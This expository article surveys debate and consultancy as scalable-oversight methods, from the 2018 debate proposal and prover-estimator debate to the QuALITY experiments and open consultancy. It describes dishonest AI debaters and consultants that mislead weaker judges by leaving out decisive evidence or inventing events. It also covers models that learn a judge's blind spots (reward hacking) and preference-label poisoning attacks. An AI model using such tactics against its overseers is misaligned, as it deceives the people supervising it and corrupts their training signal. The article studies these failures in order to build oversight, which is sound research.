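# Debate and consultancy as ways to get truthful answers and training preferences from AI models

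## How arguments before a judge become training examples

Debate and consultancy are procedures for supervising an AI model when the supervisor has less knowledge than the model. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a less able judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, a second model argues against the first before the judge decides. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Developers can use the verdicts to choose between answers or to train the model to produce more of what the judge approved. Both procedures belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models on work that people cannot check unaided.

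Arguments before a judge are needed because of how developers train language models. Human raters, or a model standing in for them, evaluate outputs, and training moves the model toward the outputs they prefer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the model to imitate. A person can judge other tasks without being able to perform them, such as a backflip in a robot's body. For harder tasks, even an explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to detect, so a rating records only that the answer looked right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue that human feedback has to stay accurate as models pass expert level if it is to remain the basis of training.

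### The protocols

For example, a judge who can multiply but has not memorized the primes might have to answer the question "Is 91 a prime number?" The correct answer is no, because 7 × 13 = 91, but 91 can seem prime because it is odd, does not end in 5, and is not divisible by 3.

In direct question answering, the judge answers without help from a stronger model. Any protocol has to beat this baseline for the stronger model to be useful. In answer-only judging, the judge sees a proposed answer, such as "91 is prime", with no arguments about it, and marks it right or wrong.

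Consultancy adds an argument from a single AI model, the consultant. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters give the consultant an answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. A consultant assigned to argue that 91 is prime can truthfully say that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, and leave out 7. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge may ask questions over a fixed number of rounds, so a judge who thinks of asking about 7 can still find the factor. The consultant also has space to reason that the judge never sees. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, so it doesn't have to defend one it would reject. It will tell the judge that 91 is 7 × 13 if it factors the number correctly, but it will argue for the wrong answer if it makes the common mistake of thinking 91 is prime.

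Double consultancy puts two consultants before the judge, one for each answer, and neither sees what the other wrote. The judge reads that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide 91 and, separately, that 7 × 13 = 91, and has to compare the two cases without help. In debate, the two models see each other's arguments. The model defending "prime" has to respond to 7 × 13 = 91, and its opponent can point out that the list of failed divisors stopped before 7.

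Debates differ in who picks the sides. Experimenters may assign both answers, or let one debater choose an answer and make the other oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer gives its own answer and a critic then decides whether to agree with it. If the proposer answers that a number is not prime, the critic can confirm the factors.

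The judge in this example sees everything the debaters see and lacks only their skill. Many experiments instead create the gap between debaters and judge through information asymmetry, by giving the debaters a text that the judge cannot read. This conveniently guarantees that current models are "stronger" than the judge, but supplying a judge with missing quotations is different from helping the judge follow hard reasoning.

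### Why a lie should be the harder side to defend

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The case for the game rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical matter. The claim holds when the question is whether 91 is prime. An agent that answers "prime" is wrong if any possible divisor works, so its opponent can refute it by naming 7, and the judge can check this by multiplying 7 by 13. If lies are generally this easy to refute, an agent's best strategy is to start with the truth.

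The judge should not stop the debate as soon as one side seems right. "AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. Each statement could change the judge's opinion, so the debate continues until an agent has nothing to say that would change it again.

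A debate can also be much shorter than the full argument it tests. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. Checking her count directly means testing every number. Irving and colleagues have Alice also state the count for half the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it again, and after about twenty such steps one number remains for the judge to test. A judge who can only check proposed solutions can solve problems in the complexity class NP. Ideally played debate extends this to PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, though the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

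Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, which used handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image, while both debaters saw the whole image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater, each committed to a label, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest label won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest label won 85.2% of the debates. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them, whereas debaters using ordinary language can make false statements. Irving and colleagues also worried that people might simply favour whatever they already believed, in which case a true answer could lose however well an agent defended it.

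In the 2018 debate scheme, judges were to vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped that rule because, in practice, a debater may fail to refute a false argument.

### When nobody can find the flaw

If 91 is replaced with the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, the Miller–Rabin test can quickly establish that the number is not prime without finding a factor. Finding a factor is so hard that a widely used encryption system depends on the difficulty. A dishonest debater can exploit this by asserting that the number is prime, dividing the possible factors into ranges, and claiming that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it challenges a range at random, that range will probably contain no factor, and the judge will see the dishonest debater's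 claim confirmed.

This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument in which neither side can locate the flaw. The 2018 reasoning fails here because a refutation has to name something specific. Such arguments also emerged in practice when Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions, as Barnes described in 2020.

One solution is to reduce the work the honest debater has to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But a debater must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large change to a computer program, the debater would have to write documentation justifying every piece of the code.

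*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that keeps debates short without requiring a debater to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It breaks that subclaim down the same way, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge. In the final round, the estimator's error is the difference between its probability and the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains in proportion to the error if it called the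 direction correctly and loses if it called it wrongly.

The large composite number shows why this helps. Say the dishonest prover divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains it. The estimator can't tell which one, so it gives each range a 90% chance of not containing the factor. The prover picks a range and claims that 90% is too low. If a check then revealed whether the factor was in that range, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time. On average it would gain nothing, and the estimator would not have to factor the number.

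Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version in two parts. First, an honest prover with a suitable argument can secure a fixed minimum payoff against any estimator. Second, for any given prover, there is an estimator using comparable computation that limits the prover's average payoff to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that is right on 60% of questions can therefore expect only about 60% of what an honest prover can secure. The estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so it stays comparable only if each round contains just a few.

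A suitable argument is stable, which means there is a limit, called ρ, on how many times likelier a wrong conclusion can be than an error in any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A proof with a thousand indispensable steps is much less stable, with a ρ of 1,000, because an error in any step invalidates it. The protocol rejects a true answer if only unstable arguments support it. This errs on the side of safety but leaves correct work unrewarded. An earlier preprint's definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

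In a comment on the 2025 version, posted beneath Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but thought that the protocol did not solve her original examples. One can always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but her problem had been to tell complicated honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often real questions have stable arguments, and they name a working training set-up as the biggest empirical task. Theorists are still working on the stability restriction. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a newer protocol and describes the prover-estimator result as covering problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

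### From a verdict to an update of the model

The theory describes what trained debaters would do at the end of training. To get there, developers have to turn each verdict into something that a training algorithm can use. With a reward, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The proposer answers a question, for example "91 is prime".
2. A critic, if the protocol has one, argues about the answer, and the proposer may reply.
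3. The judge reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the answer.
4. The developer's software converts the verdict into a number, such as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the proposer so that answers with high reward become more likely and answers with low reward less so.

When the judge is an AI model, this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Answer-only judging, open consultancy and debate can all supply the verdict in step 3, and Elasky and colleagues treat them as successive levels of reward labeller. The critic can learn from the same verdict with the opposite reward. The debate can be dropped after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a set-up in which only the proposer's first answer is used in deployment.

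The other route uses a preference pair, two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as preferred. If the judge accepts "not prime" and rejects "prime", the two answers form a pair. The outputs can also be two arguments, one that won over the judge and one that failed, and then the training produces a better advocate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO, which trains on such pairs without reinforcement learning and without a separate model to predict rewards. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

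$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred output and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the other one. π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this training. Each fraction measures how much more likely an output has become. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change counts. At the start of training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability toward the preferred output relative to the other.

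*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains why the method needs no reward model. If a model has been trained as well as possible on some reward while staying close to the reference model, one can write the reward in terms of the model's probabilities. Substituting that expression into a standard model of preferences gives the loss above.

Developers can also use verdicts without training anything. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N outputs and keep the one the judge scores highest. All these methods use the judge's opinion as a substitute for the truth. In the DPO formula, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the output the judge preferred, whether or not it is correct.

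### Errors that average out and errors that a model can learn

Suppose the judge reverses one verdict in ten at random. "Not prime" then earns a reward nine times in ten and "prime" one time in ten, so training still pushes toward the right answer, but more slowly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that random reversals make DPO perform worse. On a scale where 50 means parity with DPO trained on clean labels, DPO scored 45.9 with 10% of labels reversed and 34.5 with 30% reversed.

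Much of this loss is recoverable if the rate of random reversals is known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a corrected training objective can subtract the reversals' expected effect, unless the rate is 50%, where the labels carry no information and learning is impossible. In practice, such corrections help less than the formula suggests. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that two standard corrections held up better than plain DPO but still lost noticeable performance on safety data at the higher reversal rates.

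Now suppose that the judge tries only 2, 3 and 5 as divisors and accepts as prime any larger number that none of them divides. This judge is right about 96 of the 99 numbers from 2 to 100, erring only on 49, 77 and 91. But for 91, the judge always rewards the answer "prime" and never "not prime", so more training examples would only reinforce the mistake. A model can do very well with this judge by learning the faulty rule instead of the definition of a prime.

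Irving and colleagues noted that a model trained to imitate its supervisor can improve on the supervisor only by removing unsystematic errors. Training on a judge's rewards is riskier because the model chooses its own outputs and can shift toward the kinds the judge gets wrong, which is called reward hacking. In Google DeepMind's mathematics training, the judge's rewards kept rising after true accuracy had begun to fall. Research on deliberate tampering suggests a similar danger. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites attacks that steer a model toward a chosen behaviour by reversing a small, well-chosen subset of labels. Errors from a judge's blind spot are not deliberate, but they are also concentrated in one kind of case.

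Debate helps only if the critic points out what the judge would have missed, such as the factor 7, and the judge understands it. It does not automatically protect against a bias that the judge still has after hearing both sides. When a reader of the prover-estimator summary asked about people who systematically rate pleasant claims as probable, Irving replied that such a bias could make the scheme unsafe before the protocol came into play, and called it a big issue.

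In training, false acceptance, in which the judge approves a wrong answer, matters more than the rejection of a right one. Elasky and colleagues explain that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and either 30% or 20% of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 54 right answers, along with 12 wrong ones at the higher rate or 8 at the lower.

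| Invented example | 30% false acceptance | 20% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 8 |
| Answers rewarded | 66 | 62 |
| Errors among rewarded answers | 18% | 13% |
| Judge accuracy | 82% | 86% |
| Answer accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The share of rewards that go to wrong answers depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the judge. If only 30 of the 100 answers had been right, the judge with 30% false acceptance would have accepted 27 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so 44% of the rewards would have gone to wrong answers. A judge can therefore look reliable on easy questions and give a poor signal on the hard ones that developers want help with.

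The table's last two rows measure different things. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth, and answer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct. A better judge can improve answer accuracy only if someone trains the proposer or selects among its answers. Kenton and colleagues used judge accuracy as a stand-in for the value of the training signal, without training any debaters, and noted that the theory's guarantees hold only for debaters trained to convergence. A training study has to compare the proposer's answers with the truth before and after training. If the model in the example learned to write more persuasive wrong answers, the judge might accept 80 of its next 100 answers even though only 50 were right.

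## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Between 2022 and 2024, four studies measured judge accuracy on questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of several thousand words. Each question has four answers. The experimenters kept the correct one and a wrong one that readers had found tempting, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

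QuALITY also records how well people answered with only 45 seconds to look at the text. The two later studies used only questions that most of these readers got wrong and that everyone who read the whole text got right. Such questions have definite answers, which lets experimenters score the judge, but finding the answers takes careful reading.

In one of the stories, an alien ship carries off a group of people, and the judge has to decide what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. The story contains no bounty hunters, but a judge who hasn't read it has to rely on what the debaters argue and quote.

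### Short debates between people

The first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), involved no language models. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, half of them wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong.

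The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. They answered some questions with the story alone, some with excerpts as well, and some with both excerpts and arguments. Excerpts made the judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not. Some questions had a wrong answer that had fooled most hurried readers and that most people who read the whole story had picked as the best decoy. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments.

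Neither writer saw the other's argument, so this was closer to double consultancy than to debate. Parrish and colleagues suggested that judges might need to see each side answer the other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by having new writers attack the existing arguments. In the alien ship example, a writer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

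This time, 16 judges, picked from 32 for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when the arguments were added, and 72.2% when the rebuttals were added too. The differences were not statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that answering was worthwhile only for a judge who was at least 75% sure. Judges declined more often, but the arguments still made no difference to their accuracy.

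### Consultancy as a baseline

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University did not let the judge read the story. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The two debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then replied in turn. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, and could also question the debaters.

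The judges competed on a score:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at the start with 50% on each answer scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, giving 95% to the correct answer scores −0.07, and giving 95% to the wrong one scores −4.32. The rule rewards judges for reporting their actual confidence.

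Michael and colleagues introduced assigned consultancy as a comparison for debate. They gave the consultant twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge read the same amount in both. They meant the protocol to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to sound right to people who can't check what it says.

When people did the arguing, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The experiment did not test unaided judges, but in 91% of debates the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%, so judges usually began with little idea of the answer. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the questions to estimate that the best possible accuracy was about 92.5%.

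Consultancy looks worse by its scores than by its 74% accuracy. Judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancies and −0.89 in human debates, so the average consultancy judge would have scored higher by answering 50% and ending the session immediately. Many consultancy judges were confident when they were wrong, and they lost points for extra rounds that gave them little information.

The ten-point difference between human debate and consultancy is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04) but not very secure. Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, about four months after they began collecting debates. By then the group of participants had partly changed, and those who remained had more experience with debates than with consultancies. After an adjustment for differences between judges, the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.0487).

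With GPT-4 as the arguer and people as judges, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. GPT-4 consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges did worse when a GPT-4 consultant defended the correct answer, and were right 74% of the time.

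Michael and colleagues then read every human session in which the judge chose wrongly, about 25 debates and 25 consultancies, and labelled each with one or more causes. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. For instance, a consultant arguing for the bounty hunters could quote the ship's worry about displeasing its masters and leave out the passage in which the ship explains that they only want to study the passengers. The judge wouldn't know to ask for that passage, but an opposing debater could quote it.

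Debates failed for other reasons. In 46% of the failures, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. In a third of the failures, the judge ended the debate after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues expected honest debaters to leave out important evidence less often as they improved, but expected concealment by consultants to get worse. They also warned that their dishonest debaters might have missed strategies that a stronger opponent would find.

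### Models that select their most persuasive arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and tested what happens as the models become more persuasive. The main experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. In debates, two copies read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They wrote simultaneously in each round, after seeing everything from the earlier rounds. Debaters could write 150 words per round and consultants 300, so no transcript exceeded 900 words.

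The debaters marked their quotations, and a program searched for each one in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled matches as verified and the rest as unverified. Judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive without training them. One method was best-of-N sampling, usually with N set to 16:

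1. The debater writes 16 versions of its next argument.
2. The quotation checker labels the quotations in each version.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 Turbo, which can't see the story, reads each version next to a placeholder reply that merely asserts the opponent is wrong.
4. The software records how much probability this model gives to the debater's answer.
5. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

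The selection uses no information about which answer is correct. It favours whatever convinces a model like the judge, as training on the judge's verdicts would.

The other method was critique-and-refinement. A critic that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft argument, a model chose the most helpful one, and the debater revised its draft. This made debaters more persuasive than unoptimized ones, but best-of-N worked better.

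Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they explained their choices and how often they agreed with one another. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Without any help, people were right 60% of the time, though on a separate set of 24 questions. On the 47 questions, GPT-4 Turbo as judge scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided. It scored 92.5% when it could read the story. On a set of 400 questions, every model judge was also more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

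Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that model judges scored 76% with debate and 54% in "debate-free tests". The 54% is from consultancy, where half of the judges' advisers argued for a wrong answer. Compared with an unaided judge, debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points rather than 22. The article also describes the debaters as trained to be persuasive, but Khan and colleagues only selected among the debaters' outputs.

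Anthony Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran a small version of the experiment with the original code for about $60. He used GPT-4 Turbo in every role, 40 questions and no best-of-N selection. The unaided judge got 16 questions right, the judge of debates 33, and the judge who could read the story 34. Fleming reports an average of 57.5% for consultancy, but his own counts, 39 right with an honest consultant and 13 with a dishonest one, average 65%. With so few questions, the standard error on the debate result is about six points, so the replication supports a large gain over guessing but can't show whether selecting persuasive arguments matters.

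| Study, judge and arguers | Unaided | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | – | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo in all roles | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
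| Fleming: GPT-4 Turbo in all roles, no selection | 40% | 65% | 82.5% | 85% |

Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy for human judges than for model judges. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts that people held with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident under every protocol. It sometimes changed its verdict when the experimenters swapped the order of the two answers, and in a quarter of those cases it was still more than 98% confident. Filtering verdicts by confidence before using them as training labels would therefore be safer with human judges than with GPT-4 Turbo.

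### Why persuasiveness helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters in a tournament, built from four models with different amounts of selection and refinement. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefited from being assigned the easier answers. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another. GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16 selection was rated 141, compared with zero for an unoptimized Claude 2.1, the baseline. This difference predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would win about 69% of debates between the two.

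Khan and colleagues then gave each model two separate ratings, *E<sub>C</sub>* for when it defended correct answers and *E<sub>I</sub>* for when it defended incorrect ones. If a model debates a copy of itself, these ratings imply a judge accuracy of

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_I - E_C)/400}}$$

Accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so it stays the same if a model becomes 100 points more persuasive on both sides. Accuracy is 50% when the gap is zero and 76% when it is 200 points.

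In the tournament, models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer than the wrong one, and the gap was larger for models with higher overall ratings. When Khan and colleagues had each model debate itself on 400 new questions, judge accuracy rose with the model's rating. The trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. It was weaker when the model that selected the arguments had different preferences from the judge.

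Consultancy has no opponent to cancel out a general gain in persuasiveness. Since half the consultants defend wrong answers, judge accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_C + 1 - a_I\right)$$

where *a<sub>C</sub>* is how often the judge accepts a correct answer and *a<sub>I</sub>* is the rate of false acceptance. In Fleming's replication, the judge accepted 97.5% of correct answers and 67.5% of wrong ones, which gives 65%. A more persuasive consultant could hardly do better with the correct answers, but it had a lot of room to improve with the wrong ones. A consultant that always persuaded the judge would bring accuracy down to 50%.

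Khan and colleagues found this pattern when they applied best-of-N selection to consultants. Acceptance rose more for wrong answers than for correct ones, and accuracy fell. The researchers think the models' earlier training had made them good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selection mainly let them find deceptive arguments.

The reason the gap widens in debate is less certain. One likely reason is that a story contains more good evidence for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and a stronger debater is better at finding it. Stronger debaters did use more and longer verified quotations. As a debate went on, the model that rated the arguments gave higher probabilities to the correct debater's side and lower ones to the incorrect debater's. But none of these measurements isolates the cause.

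To check the result with people, Khan and colleagues had them judge debates between weaker models. The judges were less accurate than with GPT-4 Turbo debaters, as the theory predicts. But the two weaker models did about equally well, even though model judges had put them 139 Elo points apart. Different things evidently persuade models and people, so a developer who optimizes debaters against a model judge can't assume that the improvement carries over to human judges.

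Choosing the best of 16 arguments also puts only mild pressure on debaters to be persuasive, compared with training. Khan and colleagues found that persuasiveness stopped improving when they went from 16 samples to 32. Training could teach a debater tactics it would almost never produce by chance. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later trained debaters on the same dataset.

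### How much of the gain comes from quotations

A judge who can't read the story lacks facts more than reasoning ability, and a good quotation supplies those facts. Khan and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4 Turbo debaters use only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending a wrong answer could invent events. In consultancy, too, adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate.

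Kenton and colleagues concluded from this test that verified quotations contribute more to accuracy on QuALITY than argumentation does. This is consistent with what human judges reported during Khan and colleagues' preparatory experiments, where 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. Kenton and colleagues doubted that people supervising much more capable models would have a tool as convenient as verified quotations.

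A debate with quotations alone resembles the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which debaters chose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. In both cases, the judge benefits because two opponents choose which parts of the hidden material to reveal. Without this competition, GPT-4 Turbo judged consultants' cases 22 points less accurately, although consultants had the same quotation checker and the same total number of words. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters did, but they could still leave out the passage that would have exposed them.

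There is much less evidence that rebuttal helps. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. Letting judges ask questions made no difference to human accuracy and slightly reduced the accuracy of model judges. If the gains came mainly from debaters exposing flaws in each other's reasoning, more exchanges should have helped.

These results also help explain why the 2022 debates failed. Michael and colleagues listed three differences between their experiment and the earlier ones: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story. Debate still helped when Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds and, in half of their human trials, allowed no questions. The most likely explanation for the different results is therefore that the later judges could not read the story.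 The comparison is not controlled, though, because the studies also differed in their judges, questions and debaters.

Parrish and colleagues' judges had the story, so they could search it for "bounty" and see that the word wasn't there. A judge without the story can't check a claim that something is absent, because no quotation can prove it. The judge can only notice that the opponent, who would gain by quoting a passage with a bounty hunter, hasn't done so. That silence is useful evidence when the judge has no other way to check, but it would add almost nothing if the judge could read the story.

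Khan and colleagues also tried tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, GPT-4 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone.

Irving notes in *Quanta Magazine* that debaters have to be better than the judge in some respect, and that in these experiments their advantage was knowledge. On other tasks it might be reasoning or a practical skill. The QuALITY results apply most directly to a supervisor who has too much to read, such as someone asking a model about thousands of pages of records. Human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study settled questions by revealing an average of only 3.5% of the story. But the supervisor still needs a reliable way to verify quotations, and the question has to be one that a few passages can settle.

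Debate's lead over consultancy also depends on consultants arguing for the wrong answer half the time, which Michael and colleagues acknowledged may not be true of a real assistant. In Fleming's small sample, the judge was right 97.5% of the time with an honest consultant and 32.5% with a dishonest one. If those rates held, consultancy would be more accurate than debate, which scored 82.5%, once the consultant defended the correct answer on more than 77% of questions. When the same model read the story and answered the questions itself, it got 85% right.

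## Letting the consultant choose which answer to defend

Outside an experiment, an assistant normally defends the answer it arrived at, not one drawn at random. In *Open consultancy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed training models in this more natural setting, including models that might be trying to deceive their supervisors.

### Training the consultant to be as convincing as possible

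Roger's consultant chooses one of two possible answers to a question and justifies it. Its reward is the probability the judge assigns to that answer being correct. After training, the developers ask the consultant a new question and accept whichever answer it chooses, without using a judge. In assigned consultancy, as Roger describes it, the consultant is randomly assigned an answer to defend, and the judge still decides every new question.

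Roger argues that training will push even a possibly dishonest consultant toward choosing the correct answer, provided that the correct answer is easier to argue for. Let *c<sub>C</sub>* be the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer after reading the best case for it, and *c<sub>I</sub>* the probability that the judge gives to the incorrect answer after reading the best case for that. A consultant that maximizes its reward picks the correct answer whenever *c<sub>C</sub>* is greater than *c<sub>I</sub>*.

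Suppose the best case for "91 is not prime" makes a judge 90% confident in that answer, while the best case for "91 is prime" makes the judge only 60% confident. Under open consultancy, the consultant gets more reward for arguing "not prime", so it learns to choose that answer every time. This works as long as the correct answer has the more convincing case. Under assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts anything above 50% would accept both answers and be right half the time. To do better, the judge would have to know that 60% is suspiciously low for a correct answer.

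Assigned consultancy has one advantage, which applies when the cases for the right and wrong answers are equally convincing. A dishonest open consultant can then pick the wrong answer every time without being any less persuasive, while a random assignment still leaves the judge right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of consulting a model.

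He also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. In his first toy model, convincingness is a score that varies randomly around a slightly higher average for correct answers:

$$c_C \sim N(\varepsilon, \sigma), \qquad c_I \sim N(-\varepsilon, \sigma), \qquad \varepsilon \ll \sigma$$

The judge of a debate sees one draw of each and picks the higher. If σ is ten times ε, the judge is right only about 56% of the time. An open consultant can't predict the noise, so it does best by picking the side with the higher average, which is always the correct one. This comparison assumes that putting the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either is. Debate could make a similar gain if developers trained a model to predict who would win and used the prediction as the answer, which Roger calls distilled debate.

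Letting the consultant choose may also help because it can work out the answer before committing to it. If a mathematical claim depends on a long calculation, a debater assigned a side may find that the calculation supports its opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result.

Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with the consultant trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. For GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, he gave 50%. He expected open consultancy to share some of debate's weaknesses. Both would fail if the model argued equally well for right and wrong answers, or if it avoided trying the good arguments that training is supposed to reinforce.

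If the judge also learns and the consultant is nearly always right, the judge would come to trust it completely. Every answer would then earn the maximum reward, so training could no longer favor one answer over another. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each justification as if the side had been chosen by a coin flip. He would train the judge on assigned consultancy, using similar questions with known answers.

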